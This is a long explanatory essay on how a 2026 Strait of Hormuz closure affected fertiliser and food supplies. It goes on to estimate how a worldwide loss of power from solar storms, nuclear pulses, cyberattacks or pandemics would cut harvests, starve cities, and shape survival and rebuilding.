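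How much grain a farmer loses by using less fertiliser depends on how much the field was getting before. Oxford Economics thought that farmers in rich countries, and in heavily subsidised markets such as India, could use 10 to 15 percent less with little effect on yields. Many of their fields already receive nearly as much nitrogen as the crop can use. Suppose a farmer in Kenya grows 1.5 tonnes of maize per hectare with 10 kilograms of nitrogen, and that each kilogram adds 15 kilograms of grain. Without that fertiliser, the farmer loses 150 kilograms per hectare, or a tenth of the crop.

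The effect on food comes later because of the farming calendar. IFDC's *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026), a bulletin from a non-profit that works on fertiliser and soils, explains that countries hold only small stocks of fertiliser and that farmers cannot make up for a delivery that misses the planting season. They have to pay more, plant less or accept a smaller crop some months later. A shipment that fails to arrive in October 2026 may reduce a wheat harvest in July 2027 and raise the price of bread the next winter, when people are eating that crop.

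### Harvests and hunger

The disruption has now lasted nine months. In a March forecast carried by ReliefWeb, FAO said food markets could recover within about three months if the disruption lasted no more than one month. It said a disruption of three months or more would reduce yields of wheat, rice and maize, and lead some farmers to plant legumes such as soya beans instead.

So far, the harvests have been large. On 4 December, FAO forecast 3,000 million tonnes of cereals for 2026, only 1.7 percent less than in 2025. Its October forecast was 21 million tonnes lower, which would still have been the second-largest harvest on record. FAO's index of world food prices averaged 132 points in November, 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but well below its peak in 2022.

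Rice is the main exception. FAO expects world rice production to fall for the first time in four seasons, which it attributes to low profits for farmers and bad weather linked to El Niño. The closure could also have contributed, because much of Asia's rice is planted in the middle of the year, when fertiliser was least affordable. Rice stocks are large enough to cover the shortfall for now.

A good harvest in 2026 is only a partial test of how the closure affects farming, because the war began late in the farming year. Farmers in Europe and North America had sown their winter wheat the previous autumn, and many farmers or their suppliers had probably bought fertiliser for the spring. The wheat they will harvest in 2027 is the first to spend its whole growing season under the closure.

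Moreira da Silva said in November that Sudan's finance minister had told him food prices there had doubled in six months, and that officials in Nepal had said their farmers could no longer afford fertiliser. He warned that 45 million people might face severe food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons, according to AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The closure can't account for all of Sudan's inflation, as the country has been at war since 2023.

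A UN plan could reduce the danger. Moreira da Silva wants Iran and the United States to let five fertiliser ships through each day, whatever happens in their wider negotiations. His team says it could start within 7 to 10 days of an agreement. In October, when the team was still waiting for an agreement, he said that another few weeks' delay would mean missing the next planting season.

### What absorbed the shock

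Rerouting helped oil exports the most. By mid-October, pipelines and tankers sailing without transponders had raised Middle Eastern oil exports back above their pre-war level of 23.3 million barrels a day. This also helped farmers who did not need Gulf fertiliser, because they still had to buy diesel. But fuel remained expensive. In October, the US government's energy statisticians forecast an average oil price of $105 a barrel for the last quarter of the year.

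Lower use probably did more to bring down the price of nitrogen. If world production fell and little fertiliser was in storage, buyers must have used less overall. Some of the fall in price by September may therefore have come from farmers who had given up buying, or who didn't need fertiliser at that time of year. IFPRI warned that prices could rise again when seasonal demand returned. A return to pre-war prices helps farmers who can still afford to buy, but it doesn't mean the missing supply has been replaced.

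Producers outside the Gulf could have replaced more of the lost nitrogen supply than they did. The Food Security Portal notes that several big exporters outside the region kept restricting their sales. China, for example, limited exports until the end of August to protect its own farmers. Chinese exports may have helped to lower prices after that, but world nitrogen output was still on course to fall for the year. Arita and colleagues stress that such policies could considerably ease or worsen the shock, so governments far from the Gulf controlled part of the outcome.

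Grain stocks protected consumers. The 2025 harvest was the largest ever, and FAO expects the 2026 harvest to exceed the year's consumption by 26 million tonnes, which should raise world cereal stocks by 1.8 percent. Most of the increase is wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where a separate conflict is disrupting exports. The world total therefore overstates how much grain importers such as Kenya can rely on.

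### Systemic collapse or a market shock

In March, the British environmental writer George Monbiot (2026) warned in *A Potential Termination Event* of something much worse than expensive fertiliser, comparing the food system to the banks before the crash of 2008. A handful of corporations dominate each stage of the supply chain, some of them trade financial products like banks, and they keep little in reserve. He argued that the system had lost much of its diversity, spare capacity and separation into parts, along with the regulation that might stop a failure from spreading.

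The collapse he fears would begin when one large trader went bankrupt and couldn't pay the others, causing them to fail too. Farmers would then be unable to sell their crops and shops unable to buy food, so crops would rot in silos while people starved. He called the war "just the right kind of event" to set this off, but he did not predict that the Hormuz closure would cause it.

IFPRI's researchers describe the same closure as a large supply shock in a working market. Scarcity raises the price, buyers use less or go elsewhere, and the people who can't pay suffer most. Poor farmers can drop out of the market even while it continues to function. Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* that the food system had largely adjusted to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though they thought the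 new conflict posed different problems.

Events up to December fit IFPRI's account better. Nitrogen became cheaper while phosphate stayed expensive, as one would expect if prices followed the scarcity of each product. FAO still described most food supplies as comfortable. The system also coped when exports from the Gulf and through the Black Sea were in difficulty at the same time, which is close to one of Monbiot's own scenarios, in which two chokepoints close at once.

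This is weaker evidence against Monbiot than it might seem. He describes the system as robust yet fragile but doesn't say how large a shock would make it collapse, so almost any amount of survival is compatible with his view. His claim about the traders' finances would be easier to test if regulators made the companies publish what they owe one another. He admits that nobody outside the companies knows how exposed they are.

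FAO's warnings were also more alarming than the outcome so far. In May, it said a "severe" food price crisis could follow within 6 to 12 months, according to S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026). World food prices fell in November, the first month of that period, but the period does not end until May 2027.

### What the 2027 harvests could settle

If the 2027 harvest is poor, it will be hard to separate the effects of the closure from those of El Niño. In October, American forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño by the end of the year at 83 percent. South African farmers may plant about 10 percent less maize, which FAO attributes to the cost of fertiliser and fuel and the risk of drought. Argentina, where El Niño usually brings helpful rain, expects a good crop.

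Comparing crops in the same district would help to separate the effects of a fertiliser shortage from those of the weather. Maize needs a lot of nitrogen fertiliser and soya beans need hardly any, but both grow in the same weather. If maize falls further behind soya in 2027 than it did in earlier strong El Niño years, such as 2015–16, a lack of nitrogen is the likely reason. Researchers could also compare countries that normally buy fertiliser from the Gulf with neighbours that don't.

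IFPRI's account would gain support if world cereal output stayed within about 5 percent of its trend, with the worst losses among poor importers of fertiliser. A 5 percent shortfall would be roughly the most that missing Gulf nitrogen could cause, plus a small allowance for phosphate and the weather. Prices would rise, but this would increase supply, and yields would recover once fertiliser was affordable again.

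A larger fall would not by itself prove Monbiot right, because drought in several breadbaskets could cause one without any financial contagion. The best evidence for his view would be traders going bankrupt one after another in places with plenty of grain, while importers who could pay were unable to get deliveries. The failure would then be in the links between buyers and sellers, where he expects it.

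## What losing industrial infrastructure would do to food

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off part of the world's fertiliser supply but left power stations, tractors and lorries running. If electricity failed worldwide and stayed off, factories would stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel at the same time, and no country would be left undamaged to supply the others. Moersdorf and colleagues list four events that might cause this: an extreme solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, coordinated cyberattacks and a very deadly pandemic. Any of them would have to disable most of the world's grids and prevent them from restarting, and the Iberian blackout did neither.

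### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes ejects a vast cloud of charged particles. When one hits the Earth's magnetic field, the field fluctuates and drives electric currents through the ground. Some of this current enters power grids through the earth connections of large transformers. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) describes two kinds of harm it can do there. It can saturate a transformer's iron core with magnetism, so that some of the magnetic field leaks out and overheats the windings and their insulation. Saturated transformers also absorb more reactive power, which can lower the voltage until the grid collapses.

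Operators can often recover from a voltage collapse within hours, but they have to replace a burnt-out transformer. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) describes how a geomagnetic storm brought down Québec's grid in March 1989 through seven failures in 57 seconds. GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* reports that the damaged equipment included two major transformers, but that 83 percent of the power was back within nine hours.

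The largest solar storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, set some telegraph stations on fire. Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026), in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, put the chance of another that size at 3 to 12 percent per decade, or 26 to 72 percent per century. The British government gives severe space weather a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026), while Hapgood, Horne and Angling's range implies 1.5 to 6 percent. Their estimate is probably better, because the government sorts risks into a few broad bands.

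Estimates of the damage differ far more. According to GiveWell, John Kappenman, a consultant on geomagnetic storms, thinks the worst storm in 100 to 200 years could destroy large transformers throughout the world and leave it without power for years. Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated in 2013 that a Carrington-sized storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting from 16 days to one or two years, according to *Understanding space weather to shield society* (2015).

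Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, found a much smaller danger. They estimated the currents that storms would drive through the grids of Europe and North America and how hot the transformers would get. Utilities often keep one spare for a bank of three transformers, so they assumed that an area would lose power for months or years if more than a third of its transformers overheated. They estimated that a once-in-10,000-year storm would cut off power this way to about 7.4 million people in Europe and 4.1 million in North America, or roughly 1 percent of the population. A complete global outage did not seem possible under their assumptions.

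Reviewers found serious flaws in this work, and the team lacked the resources to correct them. The ground conductivity data were so coarse that predictions for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The model also leaves out voltage collapse, which would cut power to many more people, though mostly for hours or days. Still, the researchers work for ALLFED, which exists to prepare for global food catastrophes, so they had no obvious reason to understate the danger.

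Other evidence also suggests that damage would be patchy. Hapgood and colleagues report that the most intense currents cover a few hundred kilometres at most, and that the severe storm of May 2024 did not damage the British grid. The British government expects a Carrington-sized storm to cause localised power cuts. Forecasters can usually give 18 hours to four days' warning, which is enough for operators to prepare to switch off vulnerable transformers. But forecasters can judge a storm's strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure* (2023) warns that a catastrophic storm would affect every country at once, so none could help the others. Such a storm would affect satellites and radio in every country, but it is much less likely to damage transformers in all of them.

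A far larger storm is harder to rule out. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) counted 2,889 flares on 2,527 Sun-like stars, and each flare was at least ten times as energetic as the Carrington flare. Other studies have found much lower rates, and nobody knows whether the Sun behaves like these stars. Even a flare that large could damage a grid only if it came with a cloud of particles that hit the Earth, because the cloud causes the ground currents.

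### Nuclear pulses, cyberattacks and pandemics

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out gamma rays, which produce an electromagnetic pulse on their way down. The pulse puts thousands of volts into wires and can ruin control equipment. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. One explosion could affect the whole of the mainland United States, but a worldwide failure would take several explosions. Moersdorf and colleagues expect most of the damage to fall on the countries at war and their neighbours.

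Experts disagree about how long the damage from an electromagnetic pulse would last. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 that parts of the country could be without power for months or years. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a single pulse could black out a large region but would destroy few large transformers. The probability of such a pulse cannot be estimated from historical records, because it depends on whether governments fight a nuclear war. In such a war, smoke from burning cities might harm harvests more than the pulse.

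Cyberattacks on grids have so far been small. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and technicians restored it within six hours by operating switches by hand. A longer outage would require attackers to break machinery. American engineers showed that this is possible in principle in a 2007 test, when they wrecked a large generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. An older edition of Britain's risk register, as described by The Record, estimated that restoring gas infrastructure after a cyberattack would take about three months. To cause a worldwide failure, attackers would have to break machinery on hundreds of grids with different equipment and software. Past attacks are a weak guide to that risk, particularly now that AI finds software flaws faster.

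A pandemic could reach every country without anyone planning it. It could stop the grid if too many grid workers were ill, dead or afraid to come to work, though Moersdorf and colleagues think the disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a catastrophic pandemic in the 5 to 25 percent likelihood band, but that category includes outbreaks much too mild to stop a grid. It lists a national power cut separately, as a low-likelihood risk. Utilities can also protect a small number of essential staff, as New York's grid operator did in 2020 by housing control-room workers on site. Most equipment would survive a pandemic, so the survivors could restart the grid if enough of them knew how.

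There is no strong evidence that any of the four could cause a worldwide outage lasting years. Solar storms are the best studied, and the better evidence points to regional damage. A regional failure could still cause a serious food shock. The United States grows about a fifth of the world's crop calories, so a 48 percent loss there would remove nearly 10 percent of the world total, more than any harvest shock since 1961.

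### Replacing large transformers

Waits of more than two years for a large transformer are fairly recent. Moersdorf and colleagues still put the wait at 12 to 24 months. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* gives an average of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The units that connect power stations to the grid take longer, and Power Magazine reports a wait of 144 weeks from a 2025 survey. PwC analysts put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

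Transformer manufacturers can't expand quickly. A Hitachi Energy executive explains in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that equipment for a new production line can take two to four years to arrive. New engineers also need time to learn the design work, and transformer cores require electrical steel, which is in short supply.

These figures include a long wait for a factory slot, so they probably overstate how long an emergency replacement would take after a regional disaster. Governments could give damaged grids priority and divert transformers ordered by other customers. Hapgood and colleagues say that fitting a spare from elsewhere in Britain takes one or two months. After a worldwide failure, though, the published waits would be a poor guide to replacement times, because the transformer factories and steelworks would have no electricity.

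### How far harvests would fall

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect on maize, rice, soya beans and wheat by comparing farms that now use many industrial inputs with farms that use few. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and collected each cell's yield in about 2010. They also recorded its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, along with its temperature, moisture and soil. For each crop, they then fitted the equation

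ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where each x is one of these inputs or conditions and each β measures its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, an input changes the yield by a percentage instead of a fixed number of kilograms. If the β for machinery were 0.3, for example, a farm that lost its tractors would keep e^(−0.3), or 74 percent, of its yield.

The researchers fitted the equations to 80 percent of the cells and tested them on the rest. Irrigation made the largest difference to maize, machinery to soya beans and nitrogen to wheat, whose yield was 45 percent lower with the least nitrogen than with the most. They then changed the inputs to represent two phases:

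1. In the first year, farmers still have diesel for their tractors, but they have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. Irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is little manure.
2. From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out. The only added nitrogen is manure from working cattle, with one animal for every five hectares.

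| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Losses in the second phase reach 75 percent in some heavily industrialised farming regions, including parts of Central Europe. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 percent on average, and Europe and South America about 44 percent. Africa loses the least, an average of about 26 percent across the two phases. That average gives more weight to the most productive farms, and many African areas that use few inputs lose very little.

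This method's main weakness is that it uses differences between places to predict a change over time. A farmer in Nebraska who lost a tractor would not have the hand tools, seed and practice of a farmer in Malawi who never had one, so the first harvests could be worse than the model predicts. Working 1.5 billion hectares of cropland with one animal for every five hectares would take 300 million cattle. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, but few had ever pulled a plough.

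Comparisons between places can also mislead about causes. The model implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, perhaps because of mismatched data or because farmers spray most where pests are worst. It also tends to overestimate yields in the poorest farming areas. The researchers recorded no change in any cell where the model predicted higher yields after the catastrophe, so the small losses in much of Africa are less certain than they look.

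The model leaves out improved seed varieties because no detailed world map of them exists. Moersdorf and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the losses too low. Most maize grows from hybrid seed, which farmers buy every year because saved seed yields less, and there may not be enough seed of traditional varieties to replace it. But the omission could also make the estimate too high. Farms that use a lot of fertiliser usually plant improved varieties too, so some of the benefit attributed to fertiliser may come from the seed.

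The nitrogen assumption is probably too pessimistic for later years. One animal produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or 8 kilograms for each of the five hectares it has to fertilise. Chinese farmers once managed about 50 kilograms per hectare without synthetic fertiliser. Modern farmers could relearn those methods, but not in time for the second harvest. An earlier study assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels and estimated a 60 percent loss, which may be closer to the truth for the first few years after the stocks run out.

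### What would happen to trade

Jehn and colleagues put the second-phase losses into their model of the grain trade and compared the result with a nuclear war in which India and Pakistan use 250 weapons and fires send 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, darkening the sky. The typical country's wheat yield falls by about the same percentage in both catastrophes, but most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports after the infrastructure loss and 50 to 100 percent after the war.

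The difference arises because soot cools high latitudes most, including Canada, Russia and the northern United States, while losing industry reduces harvests more evenly. Soot would leave Australia as the only large wheat exporter, but if only industry were lost, every major exporter would still have something to sell. Most countries would then lose 20 to 30 percent of their wheat imports, though some in Africa and Europe would lose 40 to 60 percent. If a nuclear war also destroyed the grid, many countries would lose 70 to 100 percent of their food imports. This combined case is the more relevant one for electromagnetic pulses.

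The model leaves out prices, export bans and transport failures. A country that grows 100 tonnes, uses 60 at home and exports 40 would have 55 tonnes after a 45 percent loss. In the model, it would still export 22 tonnes and keep 33, just over half of what it used before. A real government would probably ban exports, unless much of the 60 tonnes had been feeding animals. Even a willing exporter would need fuel for ships and electricity for ports. Jehn and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum and think that losing infrastructure could disrupt trade more than the war would if these effects were included.

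### Enough calories on paper

Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat 55 percent of the world's crop calories directly, animals eat 36 percent, and biofuel and other industrial uses take 9 percent. Animals return only about an eighth of the calories in their feed as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59 of every 100 calories that farmers grow, 55 directly and 4 through animals.

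Maize supplies about 41 percent of the calories in the four crops that Moersdorf and colleagues studied, wheat 26 percent, rice 21 percent and soya beans 12 percent. Weighting the losses by these shares gives an overall loss of about 30 percent in the first year and 45 percent once stocks run out. The table assumes that all other crops fall by the same amount and that people eat everything left.

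| Case | Calories left out of every 100 grown today | Compared with the 59 people get today |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 70 | 19% more |
| Stocks exhausted | 55 | 7% less |
| Return to pre-industrial yields | 40 | 32% less |

People could manage on less food than they get today. The world's food supply is nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person a day, including what households waste, and relief agencies plan for about 2,100. If people wasted nothing and shared the food equally, they would need about 41 of the original 100 calories, well below the 55 left after stocks ran out. But farmers have to keep some grain for seed, and without powered dryers and stores, more of the crop would rot or be eaten by rats. If seed and these losses took a fifth of the harvest, the 55 would fall to 44, just above the 41 needed. At pre-industrial yields, there would not be enough food even before subtracting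 seed and losses.

The calculation also requires people to stop feeding grain to animals almost immediately. They would have to slaughter most of the world's pigs, poultry and cattle within months, then salt, dry or quickly eat the meat, because refrigerators would not work. If farmers kept their herds alive through the first winter, hoping the power would return, the animals could eat much of the surplus.

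### Why cities could starve anyway

A city of 10 million people needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, or 240 large lorryloads, to provide 2,100 kilocalories each. If each round trip were 200 kilometres, the lorries would burn about 14 tonnes of diesel a day. Supplying half of humanity this way would take only about 2 million tonnes of diesel a year, or 10 million if the round trips averaged 1,000 kilometres.

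Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that 147 million tonnes of diesel would be in storage above ground after a catastrophe. Farms need about 111 million tonnes a year, and the remaining 36 million would be enough to move grain to the cities for a year, but only if almost nobody else used any diesel. The world normally burns about 1.4 billion tonnes a year, so drivers, factories and backup generators could use up the spare 36 million in less than ten days. Governments would have to seize the fuel within the first week, when many of their phones and computers no longer worked, and find a way to pump it out of the tanks.

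Water would run short before food did. Most cities pump and treat their water with electricity, so many buildings would have no water within a day or two. People would drink from rivers containing untreated sewage, and infections would spread among people who were already hungry, as they did in the Irish famine. Many residents would leave to look for water, which would make it harder to distribute the food that did arrive.

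The world's grain reserves, enough for four to seven months, would be of little use to cities far from them. Much of the surplus feed maize would be in places such as Iowa and northern China, while Cairo and Lagos rely on grain that arrives by sea. Grain keeps without refrigeration, but city dwellers would need a way to grind and cook it, and many would have neither cash nor a working bank card to buy it.

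In the second year, with no diesel left, the same city would need 12,000 half-tonne cartloads of grain a day. If each round trip took a week, it would need 84,000 carts constantly on the road, and oxen to pull them. Someone would have to build the carts and train the animals during the first year, while the lorries were still running.

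## Whether people could survive and rebuild after a global collapse

A worldwide loss of electricity could kill most city dwellers without bringing humanity close to extinction. Survival would not guarantee recovery, because a few thousand farmers could keep the species going without being able to run a steelworks. The philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers as existential catastrophes.

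### Why collapse alone would probably not cause extinction

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez published one of the most detailed studies of the question. She defined collapse as the failure of almost all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. She estimated that the survivors would probably die out within a generation only if 99.999 to 99.9999 percent of people died at the start, leaving 80,000 to 8,000 alive.

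A population can recover from very small numbers. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews living today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

Survivors would also live far apart, so one flood or crop failure would not reach them all. If n groups each independently have a chance q of dying out, the chance that they all die out is qⁿ. The table applies this to 8 million survivors, about a thousandth of today's population, assuming each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out.

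| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that groups of 100,000 or a million people would nearly always die out completely, which Rodriguez finds implausible. The assumption that the groups' fates are independent is a more serious weakness. If a single cause has a 5 percent chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5 percent, however many groups there are.

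Many survivors would already know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them to be able to carry on without industry. Others could live on leftover food stocks while they learned to farm. The stocks would last billions of people only a few months to a year, but they could feed a much smaller population for a decade or more.

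Living off the land is hard to learn. More than 100 men on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 died in a region where Inuit hunters lived well. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the skills such explorers had lacked and found almost all of them. But a handbook is a poor substitute for practice, and the farmers are much stronger evidence.

For a disaster that kills half of humanity and then causes a collapse, her estimates of how many people would survive range from millions to a few billion. Her study is therefore more useful as an argument that extinction is unlikely than as an estimate of the death toll. Ord and William MacAskill, another philosopher, also think extinction is unlikely. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill considers a case in which 99 percent of people die. That would leave about 80 million, roughly the world's population 3,000 years ago.

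### Disasters that could accompany the collapse

Some events that could destroy the world's infrastructure would also harm the survivors directly. Rodriguez writes that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern by 5 to 10°C. Farmers who use few inputs could cope with a loss of fertiliser but not with frost in summer. She expects some farming to continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa, until the climate recovers, within about ten years.

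Disease is the single cause that could most plausibly reach every group, because travellers could carry it around the world before transport stopped. Fear of infection could also keep survivors apart by making them avoid strangers. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, which it could do within a generation if it wanted to.

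It is much harder to estimate how violent survivors would be. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after floods and earthquakes, but those people can expect help within days. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize the remaining food and kill or starve their rivals until there is enough for everyone left. She says she spent only one or two hours on this question. Fighting might also destroy seed, tools and draught animals, and then the food supply would shrink along with the population.

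The world's 440 or so civilian nuclear reactors would lose many of their operators. Reactor fuel needs cooling even after a shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup generators and three reactors melted down. Backup generators typically have enough diesel for about a week. The reactor fuel would give off far less heat by the time the diesel ran out, but many plants would still need working pumps to cool it.

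Rodriguez could not estimate how many reactors would melt down, but she thinks large areas would escape contamination. The Chernobyl disaster contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it at non-lethal levels. Australia covers almost 3 million square miles and has one reactor. Abandoned dams and chemical plants could also kill many people, but mostly those living nearby.

In Rodriguez's worst case, a war with nuclear and biological weapons leaves 800,000 people alive. She still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely, though she is less confident than in her milder cases. Much would depend on whether people survived in places that escaped both the worst cold and the infection, such as remote southern islands.

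### Why a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones

Some survivors of past collapses lived better than their parents had. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Luke Kemp said that people in the former Western Roman Empire grew taller after it fell and had fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay. He thinks this was partly because there were fewer people, so workers were scarce and could demand better pay, as they did after the Black Death. Families also ate more animal protein once they no longer had to grow so much grain for tax collectors.

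These benefits depended on where people lived. In parts of Britain, Kemp said, a prosperous market town could shrink to a small trading village within a lifetime. A peasant in Spain might have noticed little except that the tax collector spoke a different language.

Height is disputed evidence of well-being, as it is for the first farmers. A reader's comment on *The people's history of collapse* quotes the historian Bret Devereaux, who notes that other signs, including diet, improved under the Roman Empire even as people became shorter. A 2019 study by Willem Jongman and two colleagues attributed the decline in height mainly to diseases that spread through dense populations and along trade routes. Wealthy Romans also tended to cremate their dead, so the surviving skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor.

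Kemp's abstract in NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023) describes past collapses as usually "a good thing for most people" but adds that this is set to change. *The people's history of collapse* gives three reasons. States now have nuclear weapons and other technologies that would make any conflict far deadlier. Climate change and other environmental damage have made the planet less hospitable to people who would have to start again. A highly interdependent economy also can't easily return to a simpler form.

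The main obstacle to feeding people after a collapse would be the loss of a simpler economy to return to. A Roman peasant could keep the farm after losing the empire, but a modern city dweller would lose the water supply. The essay also says the failure of one network would probably bring down the whole system. Recent blackouts and software outages don't support that, but they were too small to refute it. After a worldwide failure, higher wages and more land per person would benefit only those who survived until they could bring in a harvest.

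### Rebuilding without neighbours

After past collapses, people often relearned lost skills from neighbours who had kept them. Greeks stopped writing after the Mycenaean palaces fell, and some four centuries later they adapted the alphabet of Phoenician traders. In the 1820s, an epidemic struck an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland and killed many of its older members, who knew how to build kayaks and make bows. The group lived without either for about 40 years, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them to make both again.

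Modern recoveries have also depended on outside help. MacAskill cites Hiroshima, where some districts had electricity again the day after the atomic bomb fell. But the repair crews could draw on people and equipment from elsewhere in Japan, and after a worldwide failure every country would need its own crews at home.

Damage would probably be uneven, so some places might recover early enough to help others. Australia is a strong candidate because it has a small population, large grain surpluses, and its own coal and iron ore. But it imports most of its fuel and much of its machinery, so it might struggle to keep its mines and railways running. New Zealand grows far more food than it eats, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Help from either country might come too late to prevent famine on other continents, but it could still provide skills and equipment for rebuilding.

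If no region kept its industry, people would have to industrialise again. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord is optimistic about recovery because isolated peoples have built civilisations independently at least seven times. That is good evidence that survivors could return to farming and cities, but weaker evidence that they could rebuild industry, which began only once, in 18th-century Britain. Industry then spread so quickly that no other country had time to develop it separately, so nobody knows how rare the right conditions are.

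### Fuel, scrap metal and books

The first industrial countries used up much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology after a disaster, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2022 that survivors would struggle to find oil because the accessible deposits are mostly gone. He thinks they could still dig large amounts of coal from near the surface in countries such as China and Russia.

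MacAskill argues that the world should stop burning fossil fuels partly to leave some for a future recovery. Ord is less worried, because abandoned mines could make coal easier to reach than it was in the 18th century. That is plausible for open pits, but deep mines flood when their pumps stop.

Charcoal could replace coal on a small scale, and some Brazilian companies already smelt iron with it. Making a tonne of iron takes about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, which comes from roughly 3 tonnes of dry wood. If a hectare of managed woodland yields 5 tonnes of wood a year, Britain's iron output in 1800, about 200,000 tonnes, would have needed some 120,000 hectares, less than 1 percent of the island. Making the 1.9 billion tonnes of steel now produced each year this way would need over a billion hectares, more than a quarter of the world's forests.

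Dartnell expects forests to spread over abandoned farmland after a great loss of life, so survivors would have plenty of wood at first. As their numbers grew, they would face the same competition for land that made wood expensive in Elizabethan England and pushed people towards coal.

Metal would be easier to find than fuel, because people have already dug it up and refined it. Dartnell points out that even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. The world has roughly four tonnes of steel in use for each person now alive, so a small surviving population would have far more than it could need for generations.

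Windmills and water wheels could turn simple generators. Existing solar panels would work for years, but survivors could not easily make new ones, because the silicon has to be extremely pure. Dartnell suggests using mirrors to boil water for steam engines instead. He doubts that the mirrors could provide enough heat for smelting metal or making concrete. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer to whether an industrial civilisation could arise without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

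Survivors might find skills harder to recover than materials. The Long Now article describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting ore and making plastic himself. It worked for thirty seconds. Dartnell thinks ordinary libraries would help less than their size suggests, because their books explain today's methods without the simpler steps that lead to them. He wants someone to assemble a collection that starts with basic tools and works upwards.

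Some knowledge would be valuable even without industry. Knowing that microbes cause disease, for example, gives people a reason to boil water and keep sewage away from wells. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from beach sand, soda ash, and either seashells or chalk. Survivors could grind such glass into a microscope lens.

Japan provides an encouraging example of learning from books. Around 1850, craftsmen in the domain of Saga used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. They succeeded without foreign instructors, after repeated failures. But Saga also had experienced metalworkers, a functioning government and enough food. Survivors would need a reliable food surplus before they could spare people for such experiments.

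### What preparations would change

Grain reserves would give people time to repair a power grid or learn to farm. Storing an extra month of food for everyone, at about 0.6 kilograms per person a day, would take some 150 million tonnes of grain, or 5 percent of a year's cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $37 billion, plus storage. Governments would need to buy it gradually to avoid sharp price rises, and keep it near cities such as Lagos and Cairo. Switzerland requires importers to hold three to four months' supply of staple foods, which costs each consumer roughly 10 to 15 francs a year.

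Cities would need emergency water within days. In much of Africa, a drilled well with a hand pump costs about $10,000 and serves some 300 people. A city of 10 million would need about 33,000 such wells, costing $330 million. Many cities have polluted groundwater, so residents would also need chlorine or fuel to make it safe. Backup generators at waterworks would deliver far more water, but only while their fuel lasted.

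Manual controls can shorten an outage if the equipment is intact, as they did in Ukraine after the 2015 cyberattack, but utilities have to keep the switches and train staff to use them. In 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had crews practise restarting an isolated section of grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team acting as hackers interfered.

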